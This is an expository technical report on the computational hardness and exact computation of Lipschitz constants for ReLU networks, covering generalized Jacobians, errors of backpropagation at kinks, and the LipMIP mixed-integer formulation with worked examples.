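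All of these methods become much slower as we ask for more accuracy. The running time of Cao, Qi and Wang's deterministic algorithm is proportional to ε to the power −(d − 1)/2, apart from factors that depend on d and the size of the network. With ten inputs, one more decimal digit of accuracy takes about 30,000 times as long. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable, no deterministic algorithm runs in time bounded by a function of d times a polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε. In their reduction, the squared constant is larger when the graph contains a matching pattern, by a fraction that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the graph. An algorithm accurate enough to detect this difference would tell the two cases apart, and if its running time were polynomial in 1/ε, the extra accuracy would add only a polynomial factor.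 Cao, Qi and Wang prove under the Exponential Time Hypothesis that the exponent of 1/ε must grow in proportion to d.

Approximation is much harder when output weights can be negative. In the clique reduction, the constants in the two cases differ by a factor of T²/(T² − 1), where T depends only on the number of colours, not on the size of the graph. If an algorithm could approximate the constant of any one-hidden-layer network within a factor of 1 + ε in time g(d, ε)·Nᶜ, setting ε = 1/(4T²) would give a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding cliques. So unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, no such algorithm exists for networks with mixed-sign output weights, although several exist for networks with positive ones. The clique reduction does not rule out a fast algorithm for one fixed accuracy, such as 10 percent.

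### One input and many layers

With a single input and a single hidden layer, the constant is easy to compute. Each of the n neurons switches at one point, so the line has at most n + 1 intervals, and we can check the slope on each. With h hidden layers, the number of intervals can grow like nʰ, which is exponential in depth. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, published in June 2026, uses this growth to encode MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many "this or that" conditions as possible.

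The basic component is the tent function

g(x) = R(2x) − 2R(2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it twice gives two tents, because the first application sweeps the range from 0 to 1 twice, once forwards and once backwards. Applying it n times gives a sawtooth with 2ⁿ linear pieces, each with slope 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ. Every application takes two neurons, so 20 layers of two neurons produce over a million pieces. A single hidden layer with the same 40 neurons produces at most 41.

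For a problem with n true-or-false variables, we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal intervals and assign one setting of the variables to each. Write Tₖ for the tent function applied k times, with T₀(x) = x. The signal for variable k is

bₖ(x) = Tₖ(R(2Tₙ₋ₖ(x) − 1)).

On each interval where variable k is true, this signal is a tent of height 1 that fills the interval, and it is 0 on the other intervals. Every tent has width 2⁻ⁿ, so its slopes are 2ⁿ⁺¹ and −2ⁿ⁺¹. Replacing 2Tₙ₋ₖ(x) − 1 by 1 − 2Tₙ₋ₖ(x) gives the signal for "not k".

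To evaluate "a or b", the network takes the larger of the two signals, which ReLU neurons can compute as b + R(a − b). On any interval, each signal is either 0 or the same tent, so the result is the tent if at least one of them is true and 0 if neither is. The output adds up the results for all the conditions. On an interval whose setting satisfies q conditions, the output is q copies of the same tent stacked on one another, with slope q·2ⁿ⁺¹ on one side. The steepest interval belongs to the best setting, which gives the formula stated in the first section:

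Lipschitz constant = 2ⁿ⁺¹ × (the largest number of conditions that a setting satisfies).

For two variables A and B and the conditions "A or B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B", there are four intervals, and the tents have slope 8.

| Interval | A | B | Conditions satisfied | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | false | false | 2 | 16 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | true | false | 2 | 16 |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | true | true | 2 | 16 |
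| 3/4 to 1 | false | true | 3 | 24 |

The constant is 24 = 8 × 3, so some setting satisfies all three conditions. (Neighbouring intervals differ in only one variable. This order results from the folding and has no effect on the argument.)

The Lipschitz constant is huge, but the network is small, with on the order of n layers, width proportional to the number of variables and conditions, and weights and biases that are all 0, ±1 or ±2. The constant is a fixed multiple of the MAX-2SAT optimum, so the 22/21 limit on approximating MAX-2SAT also applies to it, even though the network has only one input.

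For the same setting, one input and unlimited depth, Froese and colleagues prove the stronger result that approximation within any factor is NP-hard. They encode many choices as the digits of one number. To choose three variables out of 100, for example, the input 70,512 has the base-100 digits 7, 5 and 12, which stand for the chosen variables. The first hidden layer computes the leading digit with a staircase of step functions, the next layer subtracts it and computes the following digit, and so on. The remaining layers evaluate a formula on the chosen variables, and one last ReLU makes the output zero everywhere unless some choice satisfies the formula, as in the positivity argument. In the MAX-2SAT networks, however, the Lipschitz constant is never 0 if there is at least one condition, so the 22/21 limit doesn't depend on recognizing constant functions.

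The digits also explain why the exponent in enumeration's running time contains the product of depth and number of inputs. A network can encode k choices in k inputs, in one input and about k extra layers, or in √k inputs and about √k extra layers. In the last case, depth plus number of inputs is only of order √k, so an algorithm whose exponent grew in proportion to that sum would solve problems with k choices much faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. Froese and colleagues conclude that the exponent must grow quadratically when depth and inputs grow together. Their proofs are for the positivity problem, which enumeration solves in the same way.

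### Optimal control laws

The MAX-2SAT network is an intermediate step towards a result about control. In model predictive control, a controller measures the state of a system, such as a chemical plant or a robot, at every time step and plans its next actions by minimizing a quadratic cost under linear constraints. This minimization is a multi-parametric quadratic program whose parameter is the state. The optimal action is a piecewise affine function of the state, with one affine formula for each set of constraints that hold with equality. Engineers use this function's Lipschitz constant to prove that a controller remains stable when its state estimates are slightly wrong.

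A quadratic program can reproduce any ReLU network over a bounded range of inputs. Each neuron becomes a variable z with two constraints: z ≥ 0, and z ≥ the weighted sum that the neuron receives. The program minimizes an objective that increases with z, so z takes the smallest value that the constraints allow, which is the neuron's ReLU output. However, raising a variable in an early layer above this value could reduce the later variables' terms in the objective. The construction therefore adds a constant to each variable before squaring it. The constant is large enough that raising an early variable always increases the objective overall. The program needs one variable for each neuron and each output, and two inequalities for each neuron.

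The program's Lipschitz constant covers all its variables, including those representing hidden neurons, whereas the MAX-2SAT formula concerns only the output. Multiplying the output by a large number makes its slope dominate the slopes of the other variables, so the 22/21 limit still applies. Therefore, even if the state is a single number, it is NP-hard to compute the Lipschitz constant of an optimal control law, or to approximate it within a factor below 22/21.

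The problem is easy when the number of variables or constraints is fixed. Each affine formula depends on a set of constraints no larger than the number of variables, so a program with 2 variables and 20 constraints has at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 formulas to check. A controller that plans only a step or two ahead has few variables, so its Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time. A low-dimensional state does not guarantee this for a controller that plans far ahead.

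The paper also counts the regions of randomly generated programs. With 5 constraints, the number levels off near 30, just below the 2⁵ = 32 possible sets. When variables and constraints grow together, it keeps rising steeply even with the state dimension held fixed. These counts show how much work enumeration takes on random programs, but they don't show that the constant itself is hard to compute there. The hardness proof relies on programs built to imitate a deep sawtooth network. Control problems for real plants have a different structure, so whether their constants are hard to compute remains open.

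## Generalized Jacobians and the errors of backpropagation

Every region in an enumeration has an interior, where the gradient is well defined. An exact method that avoids listing every region has to search over inputs and activation patterns together, and the search can land on a boundary between regions, where the network may have no gradient. The method can't exclude the boundaries, because optimization solvers handle conditions such as "at least 0" but not "more than 0". A neuron that receives exactly 0 therefore meets the conditions for both active and inactive, and the solver may choose either state. We therefore need a substitute for the gradient on boundaries, and we need to know whether the chain rule computes it correctly.

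### The generalized Jacobian

Frank Clarke proposed a replacement for the gradient in 1975. It uses sequences of points that approach x and at which the function has a Jacobian (for a single output, a gradient). The generalized Jacobian at x is the convex hull of all limits of Jacobians along such sequences, which is the smallest convex set that contains these limits. For R at 0 the limits are 0 and 1, so the generalized Jacobian is the interval [0, 1]. For a ReLU network, the limits are the Jacobians of the linear regions that touch x.

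In the three-neuron network f = R(x1 + x2) + R(x1 − x2) − R(x1), all six sectors meet at the origin, and the convex hull of their gradients is a rectangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, −1). The longest vectors in this rectangle have length √2, which is the network's l2 Lipschitz constant.

Jordan and Dimakis prove that this agreement is general:

L(f, X) = the supremum of ‖G‖ over all G in the generalized Jacobians at points of X,

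where ‖G‖ is the induced norm for the chosen input and output norms. The theorem covers any Lipschitz function, any pair of norms and any number of outputs. Jordan and Dimakis state it for every open set X, but their proof follows the line segment between two inputs, so X must also be convex, as for smooth functions. Luo and colleagues restate the theorem with the convexity condition on the function instead of the set. That would exclude most ReLU networks, and the theorem doesn't need it.

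By Rademacher's theorem, which the proof relies on, a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian everywhere except on a set of measure zero. Let M be the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over the points of X where the Jacobian exists. At the remaining points, the norms of the generalized Jacobians can't exceed M either. A norm is convex, so it attains its maximum over a convex hull at a corner, and each corner is a limit of ordinary Jacobians. It remains to show that L = M.

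A short step in the best direction shows that L is at least M, as it did for linear regions. To show that L is at most M, take two inputs x and y. If the network has several outputs, combine them into a weighted sum, choosing weights of dual norm at most 1 that make the difference between its values at x and y as large as possible. Along the segment from x to y, this sum is a function of one variable, and its total change is the integral of its slope.

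However, the whole segment may lie in the exceptional set. In the three-neuron network, the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2) lies on the line where the third neuron's input is 0, and f has no gradient anywhere on it. Jordan and Dimakis handle this with a lemma that compares each slope on the segment with slopes at nearby points where the Jacobian exists. Shifting the segment sideways also works. Almost every parallel copy intersects the exceptional set in length zero, so the output changes by at most M‖x − y‖ along the copy, and by continuity the bound also holds for the original. In the example, the gradient is (0, 1) on a copy slightly to the right and (1, 1) on a copy slightly to the left, so the output rises by 1 along either copy.

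### Where the chain rule fails

Software computes gradients by backpropagation, an efficient way of applying the chain rule layer by layer. At a kink it has to assign R some slope, and any value in [0, 1] is a legitimate choice for a single neuron. The trouble starts when several neurons have kinks at the same input. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

I(x) = 2x − R(x) + R(−x),

which equals x for every x. If the two neurons have slopes s and t, the chain rule gives 2 − s − t. Away from 0 exactly one neuron is active, so s + t = 1 and the derivative is 1. At 0 the chain rule treats s and t as independent. Setting both to 0 gives 2 and setting both to 1 gives 0, although the generalized Jacobian contains only the number 1. Maximizing over everything the chain rule can return would therefore give this function a Lipschitz constant of 2.

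Jordan and Dimakis report that the machine-learning library PyTorch returns 2 here because it sets the slope of R at 0 to 0. Luo and colleagues write that PyTorch implementations often set it to 1, in which case the answer would be 0. The documentation supports Jordan and Dimakis. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, where a convex function has no derivative, PyTorch uses the possible slope of smallest norm, which is 0 for the interval [0, 1]. In the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, a developer also gives the value as 0 and points to the source code. Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, found the same choice in TensorFlow and Jax.

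No single convention would solve the problem. Bertoin and colleagues point out that R(x) equals

R(x) + s·(R(−x) − R(x) + x)

for every number s, because the bracket is always 0. With PyTorch's convention, the derivative of this expression at 0 is s. We can choose s = 5 and obtain a slope of 5 for a function whose slope never exceeds 1. At a kink, the result depends on how we write the function down.

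Backpropagation can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) uses the function 2R(x) − R(−x)/3, whose slope is 1/3 below 0 and 2 above it. Its generalized Jacobian at 0 is [1/3, 2], but backpropagation returns 0 there if R′(0) is set to 0, and 7/3 if R′(0) is set to 1. The second value is larger than the true constant of 2.

The maximum gradient norm over all choices of slopes, however, is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the generalized Jacobian always lies inside the convex hull of what Clarke's chain rule can return. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the two sets are not equal in general. The gradient norm that backpropagation returns at one input is therefore a valid lower bound only if the input is not on a kink, or if we know that the returned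 value belongs to the generalized Jacobian there. An estimator that tested I at x = 0 would report a "lower bound" of 2 for a function whose constant is 1.

For some functions the two sets are equal. According to *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023), exact chain rules have long been known for certain classes of functions, but these classes exclude even (1 − R(x))². They do include sums of ReLU neurons with positive output weights. The same paper proves that automatic differentiation always returns an element of the generalized Jacobian for networks with bias parameters. That result concerns derivatives with respect to weights and biases, which training uses, and each neuron's bias can move its kink independently of the others. The Lipschitz constant needs derivatives with respect to the input, with the biases fixed,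 so I remains a counterexample even if we give each neuron a bias of 0.

### General position

The chain rule fails for I because two kinks coincide. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such coincidences by requiring the network to be in general position. The kink of a neuron is the set of network inputs at which the neuron receives exactly 0. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every group of k neurons, the intersection of their kinks is a finite union of flat pieces of dimension d − k. The union may be empty, and must be if k is larger than d. With two inputs, this means that every kink consists of line segments and rays, two kinks can cross only at isolated points, and no three kinks share a point.

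| Network | In general position? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2x − R(x) + R(−x) | no | one input, and both kinks are at 0 |
| the three-neuron network | no | two inputs, and three kinks meet at the origin |
| any pair R(a·x) + R(−a·x) | no | both neurons have the same kink |
| the Max-Cut network | yes | the weight vectors are linearly independent |

For a network in general position, Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule, with all choices of slopes allowed, returns exactly the generalized Jacobian at every input. Luo and colleagues quote this result without the condition, and I show that it is then false. The main step is to prove that an input on exactly k kinks touches 2ᵏ linear regions, one for each on/off pattern of the k neurons. We add the neurons in order of depth. Suppose that the first k − 1 kinks meet in a flat piece that contains the input, and that 2ᵏ⁻¹ regions surround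 it. Near the input, the next kink is flat within each region. General position ensures that it cuts through the shared piece instead of containing it or only touching its edge, so it cuts each of the surrounding regions in two. For example, two lines that cross in the plane make four regions, one for each pattern. Three lines through one point violate general position and make only six regions for eight patterns, and the chain rule gives wrong results at the two patterns that have no region.

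Every choice of slopes 0 and 1 is then the Jacobian of a real region that touches the input. Jordan and Dimakis argue that the fractional slopes fill in the rest of the convex hull. This is correct for one hidden layer but not always for two. Near the origin, consider

R(R(x1) + x2) − R(x1)/2,

where extra neurons that are active near the origin carry x2 and R(x1) from layer to layer. With slope s for the inner neuron and t for the outer one, the chain rule gives the gradient (s(t − 1/2), t). The four regions around the origin have the gradients (0, 0), (−1/2, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1). The point halfway between (−1/2, 0) and (0, 1) is (−1/4, 1/2), which belongs to the generalized Jacobian, but t = 1/2 always gives (0, 1/2). The two sets differ, but their convex hulls are equal, so the largest norm is the same and the formula for the Lipschitz constant is unaffected.

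Jordan and Dimakis also show that the networks that are not in general position have measure zero among all networks of a given architecture. Their proof adds one neuron at a time. Changing the new neuron's bias moves its kink, and the kink breaks general position only for exceptional values of the bias. For example, if two lines in the plane cross, only one bias makes a third line pass through their crossing point.

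This argument needs biases that can vary. In a network with one hidden layer, no biases and more neurons than inputs, all the kinks pass through the origin, so the network is never in general position. At the origin, every neuron receives 0 and the chain rule allows every activation pattern, reachable or not. For these networks, maximizing over the chain rule's possible outputs on any region that contains the origin therefore gives the relaxed constant, which is not always the true one.

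### How the constant jumps

In the three-neuron network, the chain rule at the origin allows the unreachable pattern 1,1,0, whose gradient (2, 0) lies outside the rectangle of the generalized Jacobian. PyTorch would return (0, 0) there, which is in the rectangle, but a search over all the patterns the chain rule allows would find (2, 0).

It is tempting to dismiss (2, 0) as an artefact, but a tiny change to the network makes it real. The following family is this report's own example, so each step can be checked by hand. Give the third neuron a threshold b:

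f(x1, x2) = R(x1 + x2) + R(x1 − x2) − R(x1 − b).

If b is positive, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (b, b) and (b, −b) is a region where the first two neurons are active and the third is inactive. The gradient there is (2, 0). The output is 0 at the origin and 2b at (b, 0), so the ratio of output change to distance is exactly 2 however small b is. If b is negative, there is instead a triangle on the other side of the origin where only the third neuron is active. The gradient there is (−1, 0), which is too short to affect the Lipschitz constant.

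| Threshold b | New pattern | Its gradient | l1 constant | l2 constant | l-infinity constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0,0,1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |
| 0 | none | none | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1,1,0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.000000001 | 1,1,0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The l1 constant doubles and the l2 constant rises by 41 percent as soon as b is above 0, so the Lipschitz constant is not a continuous function of the weights. It can jump only upwards when we move away from a particular network. If a pair of inputs has a ratio close to L, a small change to the weights changes that ratio only slightly, so the new network's constant can't be much below L.

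The same thing can happen in any ReLU network. Suppose that some neurons receive exactly 0 at an input. We can put each of them in any on/off state we choose by raising the biases of those that should be on and lowering the rest, all by arbitrarily small amounts. In deeper networks, the shifts in later layers must be large enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier ones. Every gradient that the chain rule can return with slopes 0 and 1 is therefore the true gradient of some network with almost the same biases. Random noise on the biases puts a network in general position with probability 1, but it may also change the constant we want to compute. In the example, noise on b gives 2 or 1.414, depending on the sign of the noise.

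### Solver tolerances

The jump matters for exact computation because mixed-integer solvers usually work in floating-point arithmetic and accept constraints violated by less than a set tolerance, often about 10⁻⁶. When b = −10⁻⁷, the network is in general position and its l2 constant is 1.414. The pattern 1,1,0 requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ −10⁻⁷, which no input satisfies. But the origin violates only the last condition, by 10⁻⁷, so a solver may accept the pattern and return 2. The theorem on general position assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out this error.

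Loosening the constraints can only add candidates, so an error of this kind makes the answer too large but still a valid upper bound. To check whether it is exact, we can solve a linear program for the input that satisfies the conditions of the solver's pattern by the largest margin. If that margin is far larger than the tolerance, the region exists. If it is about the size of the tolerance, the solver's answer may belong to a slightly different network.

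Training experiments show that rounding can make an event of probability zero common. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on handwritten digits in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same initial weights and the same data, but with slope 0 at the kink in one copy and slope 1 in the other. The weights stayed identical until step 65, when a neuron received exactly 0, and then diverged. They also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The choice of slope changed at least one gradient over the whole dataset for all of these sets in 16-bit arithmetic, for 40 percent in 32-bit and for none in 64-bit.

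These experiments concern gradients with respect to the weights, so they don't show how often an exact Lipschitz computation goes wrong, but they still suggest caution. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is closer to 32-bit rounding than to 64-bit rounding, even if the solver uses 64-bit numbers. Training data are also a roughly random sample of inputs, whereas a solver searches for the largest gradient, so it will find a false one wherever the tolerance allows it.

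The jump is harmless for robustness when b is tiny. Changing the threshold from 0 to b moves the output by at most |b| at any input, so a change of length r in the input changes the new output by at most √2·r + |b|. With b = 10⁻⁹ and r = 0.1, the exact constant of 2 bounds the output change by 0.2, but the output can change by at most about 0.1414.

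## LipMIP, the mixed-integer program for the exact constant

For a network in general position, the Lipschitz constant over a region is the largest gradient norm that the chain rule can return at any input there. Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, writes this maximization as a mixed-integer program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and solves it with a general-purpose solver. LipMIP computes l1 and l-infinity constants over bounded regions such as boxes. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) knows of only one other method, LipBaB, that finds exact constants for networks not specially constructed for that purpose.

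LipMIP extends earlier programs that check whether a classifier's prediction can change within a region. Those programs encode the forward pass, which computes the output from the input. LipMIP also encodes the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and both passes use the same 0-or-1 variables.

### The forward pass

The weighted sums in a layer are linear, but the ReLU is not. Jordan and Dimakis therefore build the whole computation from three operators:

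- The affine operator computes Wx + b for a fixed matrix W and vector b.
- The conditional operator C(z) returns 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. If z = 0, it may return either.
- The switch operator S(v, a) returns v if a = 1 and 0 if a = 0.

A neuron that receives z outputs S(z, C(z)).

An affine operator needs one linear equation per output. For the conditional operator, suppose we know numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. We introduce a binary variable a and require

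z ≥ l(1 − a) and z ≤ u·a.

If a = 1, z must lie between 0 and u, and if a = 0, it must lie between l and 0. Both values of a are allowed at z = 0, so the program includes the kinks.

The switch operator multiplies two variables, which a linear constraint can't do directly. Because one of them is binary, four inequalities are enough. With l and u now bounding v, the result w must satisfy

w ≥ l·a, w ≤ u·a, w ≥ v − u(1 − a), w ≤ v − l(1 − a).

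If a = 0, the first two constraints force w = 0, and the other two hold automatically. If a = 1, the last two force w = v.

The conditional constraints in the appendix of Jordan and Dimakis, z ≥ (a − 1)u and z ≤ a(1 − l) − 1, exclude valid inputs, so anyone who reimplements LipMIP from the paper should check them. For l = −2 and u = 1, setting a = 0 allows only z = −1 instead of everything from −2 to 0. A program that excludes valid inputs can miss the steepest region and return a value below the true constant.

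We can also encode the two steps of a ReLU together. If y is the neuron's output, the four inequalities

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

are enough. If a = 1, they force y = z, so z can't be negative. If a = 0, they force y = 0, so z can't be positive. Jordan and Dimakis also mention a four-inequality encoding, but the version they print doesn't tie a to the sign of z.

### The backward pass

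Let c be the vector of output weights. Backpropagation starts with v = c and works from the last hidden layer to the first. At each layer, it multiplies every entry of v by the on/off state a of the corresponding neuron and then multiplies the result by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix. The vector that remains after the first layer is the gradient g. (The recursion in the paper is off by one layer.)

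In the last hidden layer, the entries of v are fixed numbers, so their products with the binaries are linear. In earlier layers, v depends on the states of later neurons, so each multiplication needs a switch operator, which reuses the binaries from the forward pass. Sharing these binaries also ensures that the gradient belongs to an actual input. Without the forward pass, any activation pattern would be feasible, and the optimum would be the relaxed constant.

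For an example with two hidden layers, take the three-neuron network f = R(x1 + x2) + R(x1 − x2) − R(x1) and add another neuron on top:

F(x) = R(f(x) − 1.5).

Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the states of the original neurons and a₄ the state of the new one. The gradient of F is a₄ times the gradient of f, so it contains the products a₄a₁, a₄a₂ and a₄a₃. For the first product, w = a₄a₁, the switch inequalities become w ≥ 0, w ≤ a₁, w ≤ a₄ and w ≥ a₁ + a₄ − 1. These make w equal to 1 if both neurons are active and 0 otherwise.

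### Computing the bounds

Every conditional and switch operator needs values for l and u. LipMIP computes them by interval propagation, which passes a range for each quantity through the network. An affine operator with weight matrix W and bias b maps a box with centre m and half-widths r to a box with centre Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W.

On the box where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, the centre is (0, 0) and both half-widths are 1. The half-widths for the three neurons are therefore 2, 2 and 1, so their pre-ReLU values lie in [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, the ranges are [0, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 1].

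The signs of l and u divide the neurons into three groups. Luo and colleagues describe these groups in their account of FastLip, an earlier estimator. If l is positive, the neuron is active throughout the region, so we can fix a = 1. If u is negative, we can fix a = 0. Only the remaining, undecided neurons need a binary variable. On the box [4, 6] × [−1, 1], for example, the three neurons receive values in [3, 7], [3, 7] and [4, 6], so all of them are active. The program then needs no binary variables, and the gradient is (1, 0) throughout the box.

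The backward pass uses the same rules. An undecided neuron may keep its entry of v or replace it with 0, so we extend the entry's range to include 0. For the three-neuron network on the original box, this gives a range of [−1, 2] for the first gradient entry and [−1, 1] for the second.

These ranges already give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The largest possible absolute entry is 2, which bounds the l1 constant. The largest absolute values of the entries sum to 2 + 1 = 3, which bounds the l-infinity constant. FastLip computes exactly these bounds, as Jordan and Dimakis point out. With one hidden layer and every neuron undecided, the l1 bound is the closed form for the relaxed constant.

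Interval propagation is fast, but it ignores how the neurons depend on each other. It puts f between −1 and 4 on the box. The upper bound adds the largest outputs of the first two neurons, 2 each, and subtracts the smallest output of the third. But the first two neurons can both output 2 only if x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, which requires x1 = 2, outside the box. We could find tighter bounds by minimizing and maximizing f with linear programs in which the binaries may take fractional values.

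| Method | Range of f | Range of f − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1 to 4 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Linear programs | −0.5 to 2 | −2 to 0.5 |
| True range | 0 to 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The extra neuron in F is therefore never active on the box, and the Lipschitz constant of F there is 0. Neither approximate method detects this, so the program needs a binary variable for that neuron.

Loose bounds slow the solver because they leave more neurons undecided, and each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. They also weaken the upper bounds that the solver uses to discard cases, because those bounds come from letting a take fractional values. When z is negative, the constraint z ≥ l(1 − a) allows a to be as large as 1 − z/l. For example, if z = −1, a can be as large as 0.5 when l = −2 and 0.9 when l = −10, even though the neuron is off and a should be 0.

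For the same reasons, large regions are harder than small ones. The constraints need finite bounds, so LipMIP can't search the whole input space. To study random networks, Jordan and Dimakis use a box in which every coordinate ranges from −1,000 to 1,000. For networks without biases, any box around the origin gives the global constant, so a small one is enough. With biases, the box must be large enough to reach every linear region. But a large box can give neurons large upper bounds. If a neuron's upper bound u is 10,000, the constraint z ≤ u·a allows z = 0.01 with a = 0.000001, which a solver may round to 0, treating the neuron as inactive although its input is positive.

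The program can also return too large a constant when a neuron's input reaches 0 only at the edge of the region. On the interval [0, 1], the network R(x − 1) is 0 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But at x = 1 its neuron receives exactly 0, so the program can set a = 1 and return 1. That value is correct for any open interval containing [0, 1], so Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for an open set around the polytope.

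### The objective and the size of the program

For the l-infinity constant, we maximize the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An absolute value is not linear, so each entry needs a binary s for its sign. If l ≤ g ≤ u, we add a variable t with

t ≤ g − 2l(1 − s) and t ≤ −g + 2u·s.

If s = 1, these constraints reduce to t ≤ g, and if s = 0, to t ≤ −g. Because the program maximizes t, the optimal s gives t = |g|. The objective is the sum of all the t's.

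The l1 constant is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis build this maximum from ReLUs by applying the identity max(p, q) = p + R(q − p) repeatedly. With d inputs, this takes up to d binaries for the signs and d − 1 for the maxima. We can also solve 2d separate programs, one for each entry and sign, and take the largest answer. These programs need binaries only for the neurons.

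With the compact ReLU encoding, the program for the l-infinity constant needs at most the following numbers of variables and inequalities.

| Part | Binaries | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron before the last hidden layer | 1 | 8 (4 forward, 4 backward) |
| Each neuron in the last hidden layer | 1 | 2 |
| Each input (absolute gradient entry) | 1 | 2 |

For a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, one of the shapes that Jordan and Dimakis test, the program needs at most 844 binary variables and 1,928 inequalities, plus the bounds on the inputs. Most of the binary variables represent the signs of the gradient entries, and we can drop the sign variable for any entry whose range doesn't contain 0. The program grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but solving it may take exponential time because of the search over the binary variables.

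### The three-neuron network as a program

For the network f on the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the l-infinity program is

maximize t₁ + t₂

subject to −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and the constraints below, where a₁, a₂, a₃, s₁ and s₂ must be 0 or 1.

| Purpose | Constraints |
|---|---|
| State of neuron 1 | −2(1 − a₁) ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 2a₁ |
| State of neuron 2 | −2(1 − a₂) ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 2a₂ |
| State of neuron 3 | −(1 − a₃) ≤ x1 ≤ a₃ |
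| Gradient | g₁ = a₁ + a₂ − a₃ and g₂ = a₁ − a₂ |
| Absolute value of g₁ | t₁ ≤ g₁ + 2(1 − s₁) and t₁ ≤ −g₁ + 4s₁ |
| Absolute value of g₂ | t₂ ≤ g₂ + 2(1 − s₂) and t₂ ≤ −g₂ + 2s₂ |

The optimum is 2, the true l-infinity constant. One solution is x = (−0.5, 0.75) with only the first neuron active. The gradient is (1, 1), so s₁ = s₂ = 1 and t₁ = t₂ = 1.

For the l1 constant of the same network, the program returns 2 instead of 1, because it can choose the unreachable pattern 1,1,0 at the origin, where three kinks meet. To see LipMIP give the right answer, we shift the third kink away from the origin by changing the last term to −R(x1 + 0.5). The third neuron now receives values in [−0.5, 1.5], and its constraint becomes

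−0.5(1 − a₃) ≤ x1 + 0.5 ≤ 1.5a₃.

With a₁ = a₂ = 1, the first two constraints require x1 ≥ 0, while a₃ = 0 requires x1 ≤ −0.5. The pattern 1,1,0 is now infeasible, and the l1 constant is 1.

### How the solver closes the gap

There are usually too many combinations of binaries to try them all, so a solver starts with the linear relaxation, in which each binary may take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation is an ordinary linear program, and its optimum is an upper bound on the original optimum because the relaxation allows every solution that the original program allows. If the relaxation's solution has a fractional binary, the solver creates two subproblems, with that binary set to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and solves the relaxation of each. It keeps the best solution found so far in which every binary is 0 or 1, and discards any subproblem whose upper bound is no higher than that solution's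 value.

For the shifted network, we maximize the first gradient entry, a₁ + a₂ − a₃.

| Subproblem | Optimum of the relaxation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No binaries fixed | 1.667 at x = (0, 0), with a₃ = 1/3 | split on a₃ |
| a₃ = 1 | 1 at x = (0, 0), with a₁ = a₂ = 1 | keep as best solution |
| a₃ = 0 | 1.5 at x = (−0.5, 0), with a₁ = a₂ = 0.75 | split on a₁ |
| a₃ = 0, a₁ = 0 | 1 | discard |
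| a₃ = 0, a₁ = 1 | 1.5 at x = (−0.5, 0.5), with a₂ = 0.5 | split on a₂ |
| a₃ = 0, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 | 1 | discard |
| a₃ = 0, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 | infeasible | discard |

The largest value is 1. The other three programs, for the negative of this entry and for both signs of the second entry, also reach 1 without any splitting, so the l1 constant is 1. The solver finds the best solution in its second subproblem and uses the other five to prove that no better one exists.

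At every stage, the true optimum is either the best solution found so far or in a subproblem that is still open. The optimum is therefore at most the larger of the best solution's value and the highest relaxation value among the open subproblems. If we stopped after the first split, we would know that the answer lies between 1 and 1.5, and a robustness guarantee could safely use 1.5.

Jordan and Dimakis use the solver Gurobi, which by default doesn't completely close the gap between its lower and upper bounds. According to the *MIPGap* page of its manual, the search ends when the bounds differ by less than 0.01 percent of the upper bound. A strict guarantee should therefore use the solver's upper bound instead of its best solution.

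Jordan and Dimakis also stop the solver early, at gaps of 100, 10 and 1 percent. They test random networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and networks trained on synthetic data. The table shows average running times and how far the resulting upper bound exceeds the exact constant.

| Stopping rule | Random: seconds | Random: excess | Trained: seconds | Trained: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
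| 100 percent gap | 133 | 92% | 14.7 | 70% |
| 10 percent gap | 356 | 9.4% | 50.9 | 8.8% |
| 1 percent gap | 358 | 0.7% | 60.0 | 0.6% |
| Full run | 363 | 0% | 60.1 | 0% |

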